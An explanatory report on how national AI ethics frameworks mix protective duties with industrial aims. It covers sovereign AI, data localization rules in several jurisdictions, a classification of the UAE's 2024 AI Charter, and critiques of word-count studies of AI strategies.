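# Industrial policy in national AI ethics frameworks

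## AI ethics frameworks, industrial policy and why governments combine them

An AI ethics framework is an official text that sets out principles for building and using artificial intelligence. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen domestic industries, firms or skills. Many governments now combine the two in one document, so a text on "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI may also provide for data centres within the country, an AI model in the national language, or jobs for citizens.

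Australia's AI ethics framework, published in 2019, is an example of what lawyers call soft law, official guidance that companies can ignore without penalty. Its eight principles include fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a statute, and its first bans on particular uses took effect in February 2025. Some measures fall between the two. In July 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Developers that decline the code must still meet their obligations under the Act.

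The US CHIPS Act is a clear example of industrial policy. It uses subsidies and tax credits to get semiconductor plants built in the United States. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026) covers 15 such tools, including tariffs, public procurement, skills programmes and local content requirements, which oblige a firm to source part of its product domestically. Another tool, prominent in the Gulf, is workforce nationalization, which uses quotas, incentives or standards to fill jobs with citizens. Saudi Arabia calls its version Saudization, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) calls its version Emiratisation.

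### Where data sits and who controls it

Data residency, data localization and data sovereignty mean different things. Suppose a Paris hospital keeps its patient records in a French data centre run by an American company. The records have data residency in France because they are stored there. If French law required the hospital to keep them there, or limited sending them abroad, that would be data localization. Data sovereignty is the claim that a state, or its people, should govern data about them, including which country's law applies. Storing the records in France doesn't guarantee that control, because a US law, the CLOUD Act, can require American providers to hand over data they hold abroad.

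A localization law can succeed in keeping data within a country without giving that country sovereignty over it. Singh and Sengupta (2025) make this point in *Sovereign AI*, noting that local storage does not stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data. They reserve the term "data sovereignty" for full control over both the data and the technology that stores and processes it, which hardly any country has.

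Non-state groups can also make this claim. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted ownership and control of their own data against the federal government.

### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI extends the idea of sovereignty from data to the whole technology. It is AI whose data, computing hardware, models or rules are to any degree under national control. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, divide it into four parts: data, compute (chips, servers and cloud), models, and norms (local languages, values and cultural priorities). An ethics framework falls under norms, so on this account writing one is a way of pursuing sovereignty.

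They also put the trade-offs into a small formal model. Spending *x* on data, compute or norms buys a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), so each extra dollar buys less than the last, and *a* measures how well the country's institutions turn money into results. Capacity in AI models includes a bonus proportional to data capacity times compute capacity, so a country with plenty of chips and no usable data gains little. The sovereignty score is a weighted average of the four capacities, and the government chooses the weights.

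Openness to foreign technology, *O*, enters separately. It runs from 0 (isolation) to 1, yields benefits of g·ln(1 + kO) and carries an exposure cost of pO. If the government puts weight α on sovereignty and λ on risk, the best level of openness, where it falls between the two extremes, is

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k.

In the model, a government that cares more about sovereignty, or fears dependence more, should open up less. Full isolation is optimal only if the drawbacks of even the first step towards openness outweigh its benefits. This is a sensible way to argue that sovereignty comes in degrees. But the model has no term for harm done by the AI systems themselves, so a planner could maximize everything in it without testing any product for safety.

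In practice, most governments buy hardware first. In *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries. Of the projects launched in the first half of 2026, 80 percent concerned infrastructure and 5 percent concerned data. Only a few jurisdictions, including India and South Korea, had working programmes for compute, models and data together.

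### How the two policies grew up side by side

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The Recommendation is not binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Its five recommendations to governments include investing in AI research, building up data and computing infrastructure, and preparing workers for a changing labour market. Economic policy was part of the standard from the start, and the preamble gives turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace" as one aim. A 2024 revision expanded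 the safety language, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a longer and more demanding text, also voluntary. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) affirms that states may regulate data generated in or passing through their territories, within international law and with respect for privacy. It encourages national AI strategies and lists "proactive industry policies", but only as one possible answer to job losses from automation.

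One of its paragraphs encourages states to consider certifying AI systems and recognizing one another's certificates. In trade law, the procedure for showing that a product meets a rule or standard is called conformity assessment, whether the maker declares it or an outside body checks. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests or certificates. Governments that will not go that far can publish a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's.

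National strategies spread over the same years, at first mainly among rich countries. By 2024, emerging economies accounted for more than half of newly adopted strategies, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its data cover what governments have published, not what they have carried out. Japan, South Korea and Italy have gone on to pass national AI laws, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

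Industrial policy regained respectability after a long period in which governments practised it despite economists' disapproval. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund published a paper titled *The Return of the Policy That Shall Not Be Named*. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) lists the reasons governments gave for using it openly: the green transition, fragile supply chains, good jobs and competition with China. The World Bank's 2026 report reviewed development plans from 183 economies and found that every government targets at least one industry. Low-income economies target 13 on average, compared with five in high-income economies.

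### Why they meet in one text

Governments combine AI ethics and industrial policy partly for an administrative reason, which is that the body that writes the ethics text is often also responsible for growing the AI sector. The Saudi Data and AI Authority leads Saudi Arabia's national AI strategy, issued the country's AI ethics principles and supervises its data protection law. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which promotes research, convened the experts who wrote the country's 2019 governance principles. The arrangement is reasonable in one respect, since few governments have enough AI specialists to staff two agencies. But a supervisor that is also responsible for growth has a reason to be lenient with the firms that deliver it.

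Ethics texts also tend to start as part of a larger plan. In 2017, China's State Council announced a plan for the country to lead the world in AI, which scheduled ethical norms and new laws for 2025. The European Commission's 2018 programme aimed to raise industrial capacity, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. A single group of 52 experts then wrote both the EU's ethics guidelines, in April 2019, and its policy and investment recommendations, two months later.

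There is also a sincere economic argument for combining ethics with industrial policy. People avoid products they distrust, so if rules make AI trustworthy, more people will use it and the firms that comply will sell more. The OECD's preamble makes this argument explicitly. The argument holds as long as the measures that earn trust are the same ones that prevent harm. If a reassuring label would earn trust at a lower cost than a test, the argument no longer supports testing.

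### Eight safety requirements

A safety requirement is a duty meant to prevent harm from an AI system. The eight requirements below serve as a measure of how much protection a framework contains. Each already appears in some international text or law.

| Requirement | What it involves | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer looks for harmful behaviour before the public can use the system | UNESCO, for systems that may endanger human rights |
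| Outside audit | Someone independent of the developer examines the system | UNESCO, as external review |
| Incident reporting | The developer discloses failures that caused or could have caused harm | California's 2025 law on large AI developers |
| Cybersecurity | The developer protects the system against attack | OECD, in the principle on robustness, security and safety |
| Human oversight | A person can monitor, override or stop the system | OECD and UNESCO |
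| Redress for those affected | People whom a system harms can challenge the outcome and obtain a remedy | UNESCO |
| Content labelling | Text, images or sound made by AI carry a mark that identifies them | China's 2025 labelling rules |
| Limits tied to severe risks | Systems capable of very large harms face extra duties or a halt | The EU's AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" |

A framework could mention all eight without obliging anyone to do anything, so it also matters who must act, who checks that they do, and what happens if they don't. UNESCO's provisions mostly set out what states "should" do, while the Chinese, Californian and European rules bind companies.

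### Four readings of the combination

Some institutions see nothing wrong with combining the two. The OECD treats inclusive growth as an ethical principle, the first of its five. The World Bank finds that job creation and investment remain the main motives for industrial policy in developing economies, and most people would say that a government that wants its citizens to share in a new technology is pursuing a public value. The Bank's approval is conditional, however. It advises governments to begin with measures such as skills and quality infrastructure, to use subsidies and local content rules only as a last resort, and to expect little without accountable agencies that interest groups cannot capture. By that standard, a clause requiring domestic suppliers needs far more justification in an ethics framework than a clause on training.

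Critics suspect ethicswashing, the use of ethical declarations to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, comes close to this view in its essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024). The collection argues more broadly that AI industrial policy mostly promotes national prowess, that it often accompanies weak regulation, and that governments have not shown what the public gets in return. Its introduction describes AI regulation in India and South Africa as an "empty signifier", a priority that officials invoke without much legal progress. AI Now wants governments to demonstrate public benefit with evidence before they spend more. Its own evidence consists of country essays, which show how a policy came about better than they show how common the pattern is. The essays also predate the AI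 laws passed in Japan, South Korea and Italy. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 sources on AI sovereignty, argues more cautiously that ethical vocabulary can influence practice, but that its presence in a strategy is not evidence that the people affected can influence decisions.

A trade lawyer would ask whether a foreign supplier can meet the rule on the same terms as a domestic one. If it can, the rule is origin-neutral; otherwise, its ethical justification may be a disguise for protecting domestic firms. Singh and Sengupta warn that bans on foreign cloud providers can damage innovation and trade, especially in smaller economies. Tran cites research by Mügge, who found that the EU, when discussing AI sovereignty, has generally given more weight to competitiveness and legal independence than to citizens.

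Governments can also favour domestic firms through lighter rules. According to AI Now, France, Germany and Italy argued during negotiations on the AI Act that strict duties on foundation models, the large models on which other products run, would hold Europe back. The European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha had reportedly encouraged them. Microsoft bought a minority stake in Mistral in February 2024, which somewhat weakened the case for sparing a European champion from those duties. The campaign did not fully succeed, and duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

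In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies supplying governments have turned sovereignty into a product and define it to suit what they sell. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, describes sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Unlike Singh and Sengupta's four parts, that list leaves out norms. A country could meet this definition using Nvidia's chips, even if it had no say over how the resulting models behave. American cloud companies likewise sell Europeans "sovereign" clouds that keep data inside the EU but leave it within reach of US law, as in the Paris hospital example. A French minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing".

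Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil companies of the twentieth century, which spoke of partnership with Middle Eastern governments while keeping control of production and profits. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, since the oil companies came to extract a resource and the AI companies say they are bringing one. Their material also comes largely from corporate blogs and announcements, which are better evidence of what companies promise than of what buyers receive. Some buyers may do well. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and researchers could check whether they can later work without Nvidia's products. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of technology transfer.

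## How to identify industrial aims in an ethics text

A framework may forbid discrimination, promise national leadership in AI and steer public contracts to local suppliers, so any single label for the whole document will be wrong about some part of it. Classifying each duty separately is more accurate.

### A four-step procedure

1. Split the text into single duties. Each should have one actor and one required action, so a clause telling developers to test their systems and train local staff becomes two entries. A sentence that requires nothing of anyone goes on the list as a declaration.
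2. For each entry, write down who must act, who benefits and what would count as compliance. If two inspectors with the same facts could easily disagree about whether someone had complied, the entry has no compliance test.
3. Ask whether the entry is origin-neutral or favours domestic suppliers.
4. Imagine that the government had no industrial policy, and ask whether it would still have a reason to include the entry. If so, the entry is protective. If not, it is industrial. If only part of it would survive, or the answer depends on facts outside the text, it is mixed.

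Suppose a health ministry requires hospitals to buy diagnostic software from nationally owned companies, and requires an independent laboratory to test the software on local patients. The ownership rule excludes foreign suppliers and has no obvious purpose except an industrial one. The laboratory test is protective, and a foreign company can pass it. The requirement to use local patients could serve either aim. Software trained on one population can perform badly on another, so a ministry with no economic aims might also require it. But if only domestic companies can get local patient records, foreign ones will be less prepared for the test. The local-patient requirement is therefore classed as mixed until the reader finds out who has access to the records.

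The procedure needs both steps 3 and 4 because their results can differ. A free AI course for citizens is industrial policy because it builds domestic skills, but it doesn't disadvantage foreign suppliers. A ban on network equipment from a hostile state disadvantages some foreign suppliers, but a government might want it purely for security.

Step 4 requires judgement, since nobody can observe the document that a government with different aims would have written. Two readers should therefore classify the text separately and publish the entries they disagree on. The procedure also doesn't reveal motives. A government may adopt a testing rule because it hopes to sell more software, and the rule will still protect people.

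### The UAE Charter of July 2024

The UAE Government published *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) two years after a separate set of AI ethics guidelines. The charter is short enough to work through in full. The two purposes given in its introduction are to make the country a global leader in the ethical oversight and use of AI and to protect the rights of the UAE community. Another paragraph aligns the charter with the national AI strategy, which aims to make the UAE a leading nation in AI by 2031. The charter then lists twelve principles.

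| Principle | What it promises | Class | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-machine ties | AI that puts human well-being and progress first | Protective | "Progress" could include economic progress |
| 2. Safety | Systems that meet "the highest safety standards"; encouragement to modify or remove risky ones | Protective | Little |
| 3. Algorithmic bias | A fair environment and equal benefits from technology | Protective | Little |
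| 4. Data privacy | Privacy as "a top priority", alongside the need for data | Mixed | The weight of the reference to innovation |
| 5. Transparency | A clear understanding of how systems decide, which builds trust | Protective | Trust can also be a means to wider sales |
| 6. Human oversight | Human judgement to correct errors and biases | Protective | Little |
| 7. Governance and accountability | Ethical and transparent use | Protective | Little |
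| 8. Technological excellence | Global leadership, competitiveness and a better quality of life | Industrial | Quality of life is a welfare aim |
| 9. Human commitment | Technology that serves the public good and protects rights | Protective | Little |
| 10. Peaceful coexistence | Well-being and progress without loss of security or rights | Protective | "Progress" again |
| 11. AI awareness | Equitable access to AI and its advantages | Mixed | Fairness or skills policy |
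| 12. Treaties and laws | Compliance with international treaties and local laws | Mixed | Depends on the laws |

The eighth principle is the most clearly industrial of the twelve. In it, the UAE seeks global leadership to drive innovation, "enhance competitiveness" and improve quality of life, and the first two of these goals are economic. But like the other eleven principles, it gives no preference to companies from the UAE or any other country, so the government could pursue technological excellence by buying American chips and models.

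Readers could reasonably disagree about four entries. The privacy principle first acknowledges that AI development and innovation need data, then calls privacy a top priority. Some readers will see the acknowledgement as a courtesy before a protective commitment, while others will see an instruction to balance privacy against the growth of the industry. The entry is labelled "mixed" because removing the economic aim would remove the acknowledgement but leave the commitment. Transparency is protective if its purpose is to let people question a decision, but the charter also links it to trust, and the OECD's preamble shows that governments value trust partly for commercial reasons.

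The awareness principle could be about fairness or about building a skilled workforce. Fairness fits the wording better, because the principle promises access to "all segments of society" and doesn't single out citizens, in a region with large expatriate populations. The aims of the twelfth principle, on treaties and laws, depend on what those laws contain. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) lists the UAE's data protection and cybercrime laws, both from 2021, as its main AI-related legislation. If a later statute required companies to store data in the country, the twelfth principle would cover that duty without any change to the charter.

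One of the twelve principles is industrial on a strict reading, and five are if all four disputed entries are counted as industrial. A published classification should give that range instead of a single figure.

Step 2 produces a more lopsided result, because the actor is nearly always the UAE itself, which "aims", "seeks" or "places great importance" on something. No principle gives developers a specific task. The safety principle splits into two entries, a promise that systems will meet the highest standards and an encouragement to change or withdraw dangerous ones, but it specifies no standard, test, laboratory or deadline. A company that released an untested chatbot could not tell whether it had breached the principle. Only the twelfth principle has a compliance test, which comes from laws that already bind companies.

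The UAE charter's economic aims impose no burden on foreign suppliers. They also displace no safety duties, because the text contains none. A critic who suspected ethicswashing would need evidence about conduct, such as whether companies in the UAE changed their products after July 2024.

### Counting principles in six Gulf strategies

Classifying duties by hand is slow, and researchers comparing many documents usually count themes or words instead. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous et al., 2025) takes this approach to national AI strategies published between 2018 and 2024, one from each of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Albous and colleagues converted the texts into searchable form and coded them against a fixed list of themes, with a glossary of key terms in Arabic and English.

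Their coders reached a kappa of 0.78. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means that they agreed on 89 percent. That is respectable, but kappa measures how consistently the coders apply the categories, not whether the categories make sense. If "human capital" is listed under human-centred themes in the codebook, both coders will put a job-training programme there and their agreement will go up.

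Privacy appears in all six strategies, accountability and transparency in five each, and fairness in four. Human oversight appears in three, and so does robustness and safety. Albous and colleagues also calculated a score called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which search engines use to find the words that set one document apart from others. It multiplies how often a term appears in a document by how rare the term is across the collection. When Albous and Anouze reprinted the table in their follow-up paper, they spelled out the rule. A principle's frequency is 1 if a strategy names it and 0 if not, and its rarity is ln(6/d), where d is the number of strategies that name it. (The formula in the original study leaves out the logarithm, although the figures depend on it.)

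Privacy is the one principle that every Gulf government names, so d is 6, ln(6/6) is zero, and privacy gets the lowest possible score. TF-IDF is therefore a poor way to measure what governments care about, though it suits a search engine, where a word found in every document doesn't help to distinguish them. It would be even worse for finding industrial aims, because if all six governments promise economic growth in their strategies, "growth" also scores zero.

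The printed averages also don't follow from a single rule. Averaging a principle's score over all six strategies gives (d/6) × ln(6/d), while averaging only over the strategies that name it gives ln(6/d). The table shows both beside the published figures.

| Principle | Strategies naming it | Published average | Average over all six | Average over those naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
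| Accountability | 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Transparency | 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Human oversight and control | 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Robustness and safety | 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sustainability | 2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Human-centred values | 2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Collaboration and inclusivity | 1 | 1.79 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
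| Benefit to humanity | 1 | 1.79 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

The published 0.15 is an average over all six strategies, and the 1.79 is an average over the single strategy that names the principle. The 0.35, 0.58 and 0.90 match neither rule. They may come from multiplying every logarithm by five-sixths, which is correct only for a principle with five mentions. That calculation gives 0.34, 0.58 and 0.92 for those rows, but this explanation is a guess.

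Correcting the column would not make it useful. If the score is averaged over all six strategies, it rises as a principle becomes rarer, peaks when two strategies name it, and then falls, so a principle in one strategy scores between a principle in three and a principle in four. If the score is averaged only over the strategies that name the principle, it is just the logarithm of the inverted count.

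The plain counts are the usable result because anyone can check them against the six texts, and "three of six" means the same thing in every row. But small choices can change them. Albous and colleagues include Bahrain, though they describe it as lacking a comprehensive strategy. Without Bahrain, human oversight falls from three of six to two of five, while safety rises to three of five. The counts also cover only strategies. Saudi Arabia's strategy appears in neither the safety nor the human oversight row, but the country has separate AI ethics principles, so its absence from those rows doesn't show that it has no policy on either subject.

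A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a mention. Albous and colleagues counted every instance of a term, whether in a title, a description or a requirement. By that measure, the UAE Charter would score six out of six on the most common principles in their table because it has a heading for each, even though it sets no specific duty for developers under any of them.

### "Technological sovereignty" in Chinese texts

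*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the Lyceum of the Philippines University, appears to measure industrial aims directly. It compares AI governance texts from the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. In its table of ethical principles for China, the two with the most mentions are "national strategic development", with 112, and "technological sovereignty", with 98, or 22.2 percent of the total. Privacy has 36 mentions.

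The tables for the other three have no such category. The American table has a row for innovation and competitiveness, with 72 mentions, and the European table has no economic row at all. The Chinese table has no rows for transparency, accountability, fairness or human oversight, although Du's coding plan lists all four as common categories. Du's European table has no count for technological sovereignty, so readers can't tell whether European texts mention it less often than Chinese ones.

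The choice of documents also sharpens the contrast. Du compares a Chinese set that includes the 2017 plan for leadership in AI, which is an industrial plan, with a European set made up of the ethics guidelines and the AI Act. Du lists the European Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI among the European sources but leaves it out of this count. Comparing one government's growth plan with another's ethics code will make the first government look preoccupied with growth, whatever the two governments believe.

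The arithmetic has problems too. The percentages in the Chinese table add up to 107. Du seems to have divided each count by 442, which is the total without the last row. With the full total of 474, technological sovereignty falls to 20.7 percent. The American percentages also add up to 107, and the IEEE's to 110. The breakdown of innovation and competitiveness in the American texts lists 108 instances, but the stated total is 72. Some passages may fall under several subheadings, but if 108 is the better figure, the American economic category is larger than Chinese technological sovereignty. An appendix gives 364 as the number of Chinese mentions across all categories, but 364 is the total of a different table, on regulatory approaches.

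Du describes the method, including the measurement of agreement between coders, in the future tense, as a plan. The list of Chinese sources includes a standard credited to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency. A section on IEEE certification ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections", which reads like a chatbot's sign-off. These problems don't prove that the figure of 98 is wrong, but they leave no good reason to rely on it.

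### Economic and ethical goals in twenty strategies

A larger study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), codes national strategies from the OECD's policy database for the same twelve kinds of objective, including economic competitiveness and ethical or responsible AI. Competitiveness appears in 95 percent of the strategies and ethical AI in 85 percent, with less intensity. The paper gives its sample size only as "15-20", but it lists 20 countries, and 20 is the only number in that range that yields both percentages. Competitiveness therefore appears in 19 strategies and ethical AI in 17.

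The study also scored every pairing of an objective with a policy instrument, such as research funding, public procurement or regulation. A pairing gets 0 if either part is missing, 1 if both appear without a real connection, and 3 if the strategy explains how the instrument serves the objective. Economic competitiveness had its strongest links with funding and the creation of new institutions, while ethical objectives often lacked matching regulation. This scoring comes close to checking what would count as compliance. The results suggest that economic and ethical aims differ more in how many governments back them with concrete measures than in how many mention them. The coders' agreement was 0.78 on which elements a strategy contained and 0.72 on the strength of the links.

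The sample limits how widely the finding applies. Azin and Zandhessami collected the documents in January 2025, but the most recent strategy on their list dates from September 2021, before the AI Act and the widespread use of chatbots. The documents are also national strategies, which governments write largely to promote growth, so the prominence of competitiveness partly reflects the choice of documents. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier project in which software sorted 12 national strategies by topic, and notes that these were among the first such documents and dealt more with leadership in innovation. A researcher who compares an early strategy from one country with a recent one from another may therefore mistake a change over time for a national difference.

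### What word counts leave out

Vocabulary is an unreliable guide to a text's purpose, even when the words are counted correctly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policy documents with embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Documents nominally about safety also scored substantially on national security and civil rights, and documents about competition scored on industrial policy. In the study's lists of the words most typical of each field, "workforce" appears under industrial policy and "employment" under civil and human rights. A clause on who gets hired could therefore be classified under either field, depending on which word the drafter chose.

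*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) scores strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union on two separate scales. One records how strongly a document presents AI as a driver of economic transformation, and the other records whether it provides for implementation, monitoring and enforcement. A document can therefore focus on growth and still score well on the second scale, or focus on ethics and score badly on it. The study warns that strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver, and it treats its scores as a record of how governments present AI, not of what they do.

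How often a text mentions an aim is also a poor guide to that aim's practical effect. The UAE Charter mentions human well-being in several principles without requiring any company to do anything about it. A single sentence requiring hospitals to keep patient records in the country would add only one mention to any of these tables, but it could determine which companies are able to sell to hospitals.

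## How privacy principles become rules on where data is kept

Governments usually start with a principle, such as the UAE Charter's promise to treat privacy as a top priority, rather than a rule on where data is kept. Officials then turn the principle into rules that companies can follow. A health ministry might do this in four steps.

1. The ministry adopts a principle that patients' data must be private and secure.
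2. Officials sort data into classes. Appointment statistics are public, medical records are sensitive, and soldiers' medical records are secret.
3. They attach a condition to each class. For medical records they could require a safeguard, such as encryption or a contract binding the foreign recipient. Or they could require a place, and keep the records in the country.
4. Hospitals look for servers that meet the condition. If the condition is a place, cloud companies build or rent data centres there.

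Privacy concerns alone can justify a ministry's first two steps. Economic aims usually enter at the third step, when officials require data to be kept in a particular place even though a safeguard would have worked, or at the fourth, when procurement rules favor local suppliers. They can also enter at the second, if officials widen a category to include data that is unlikely to harm anyone.

India documented this process unusually openly. In 2018 an expert committee under a former judge, B. N. Srikrishna, drafted the country's first data protection bill and proposed keeping copies of personal data in India. It gave four main reasons: easier access for law enforcement, less reliance on undersea cables, protection from foreign surveillance, and the growth of an Indian AI industry. A government with no industrial policy might still have the first three reasons, but not the fourth. The economic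 aim therefore entered at step 3, alongside reasons that could have supported the same rule without it.

Legal risk can also increase demand for local data centres where no law requires them. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely, which EU law treats as a transfer. By then, TikTok had committed €12 billion over ten years to a European data security programme that includes local data centres.

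### The rules in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | What must stay | Who decides | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Sensitive government content in the cloud | The communications regulator for cloud services; the Saudi Data and AI Authority for personal data | Personal data can leave under approved contracts, company-wide rules or certificates |
| China | Personal information and "important data" held by critical infrastructure operators; personal information held by very large companies | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Exports that pass a security assessment; small volumes; travel bookings and staff records |
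| India | Payment data; any personal data the government later names for the largest holders | The central bank; the central government, advised by a committee | The foreign part of an international payment; most other personal data |
| European Union | Nothing under general privacy law; most public-sector cloud data under a pending proposal | The European Commission, national regulators and the courts | Approved destinations and standard contracts; opt-outs in the proposal |
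| Brazil | Restricted federal government information in the cloud | The presidency's security office; the data protection authority for personal data | Personal data can leave under standard contracts and other safeguards |
| African Union | Nothing at continental level | Member states | A regional convention allows transfers outside the Union to places with adequate protection |

The original 2021 version of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law nearly banned transfers of personal data abroad. The government rewrote that part in 2023, before the law took effect. Companies can now send personal data abroad for listed purposes if the transfer doesn't endanger national security or the Kingdom's vital interests, covers only the data needed, and goes to a place or recipient with adequate protection. Cloud rules are stricter for the state's own data. The communications regulator's 2018 framework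 sorted customers' content into four levels and barred providers from moving third-level content, which included sensitive content from public bodies, out of the Kingdom unless another law allowed it. The rules are still changing. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, counts three draft consultations connected with the data protection law and a new policy on data monetization, all within a few months.

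China's rules depend on volume and on who holds the data. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, must store personal information and important data in the country. "Important data" means data whose leak or destruction could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, so the class extends well beyond privacy. Other companies follow thresholds that the Cyberspace Administration set in March 2024, counted from 1 January each year:

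- A company that exports data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive, needs no official procedure.
- Between 100,000 and 1 million people, or for sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, it must file a standard contract or obtain a certificate.
- Above those limits, or for any important data, it must pass a government security assessment.

China's free trade zones can publish lists of the data that must go through an export procedure, and data not on the lists can leave the country without one. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had decided 44 applications involving important data and refused seven. The authority can block exports, but it allows most of them after review.

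India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 dropped the committee's general duty to keep copies and allows personal data to go to any country unless the government restricts that country. The rules published in November 2025 made a narrower requirement possible again. On a committee's advice, the government can name categories of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries", the large or sensitive data holders it designates, must keep in India, together with the traffic data that records its movement. These companies don't have to keep any data in India under this rule until the government names a category, and the published timetable gives companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. Separately, the Reserve Bank of India has required companies since 2018 to store payment data only in India, though they may process it abroad if they bring it back and delete the foreign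 copy within a day. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from taking new Indian customers over this rule, and the ban lasted almost a year.

Governments have loosened several of these rules for economic reasons. In August 2023 China's State Council asked for easier data exports as part of a plan to attract foreign investment, and the 2024 thresholds followed. Saudi Arabia relaxed its transfer rule while trying to attract foreign technology companies. A government that wants growth may let data leave the country because growth also depends on foreign companies, which would rather not run a separate system for each country.

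### Europe's transfer rules and the American question

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes an origin-neutral safeguard approach. It doesn't require anyone to store data in Europe, but data must stay protected when it is transferred elsewhere. The European Commission can declare that another country's protection is adequate. Otherwise, companies use standard contracts or binding internal rules, with narrow exceptions for cases such as a transfer needed to fulfill a customer's own contract.

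The difficulty is the United States, where the largest cloud companies are based. The EU's top court struck down two arrangements for transferring data there, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet European standards on privacy and redress. The third, the Data Privacy Framework, survived its first court challenge in September 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the next month. In 2026, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the framework.

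Privacy campaigners think the ruling could end the framework. noyb warns of "major implications" in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The group's founder, Max Schrems, who brought the two earlier cases, has announced another lawsuit, according to Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026). But EU and US officials told a privacy conference in November that the framework was not in danger, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

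A company planning a ten-year contract can't know who will win, so storing European data in Europe is a form of insurance. This uncertainty may well lead companies to move more data than some explicit localization laws do.

### The EU's cloud sovereignty measures

The Commission has tried a more direct approach with its own purchases. In April 2026 it awarded cloud contracts worth €180 million to four suppliers, using a scale from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (an entirely European supply chain, from chips to software). According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2, meaning that they follow EU law without the customer having to add its own technical protections. Three winners reached SEAL-3, which requires resilience against disruption by suppliers outside the EU. The fourth, led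 by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 with Google technology that European companies operate. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) sets out a second score, based on 48 criteria in eight categories, from legal control to environmental sustainability.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed extending this idea to the whole public sector. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The criteria below come from the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), except for level 4, whose wording follows the summary in Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

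| Level | Location and staff | Foreign control of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; infrastructure and customer data in the EU unless the public body requires otherwise | Allowed, if the foreign country doesn't make providers report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU | Allowed, if the provider prevents foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service |
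| 3 | Staff must also be EU citizens | Excluded, unless the Commission has recognized the country concerned |
| 4 | Full transparency and control over the supply chain | No interference from outside the EU |

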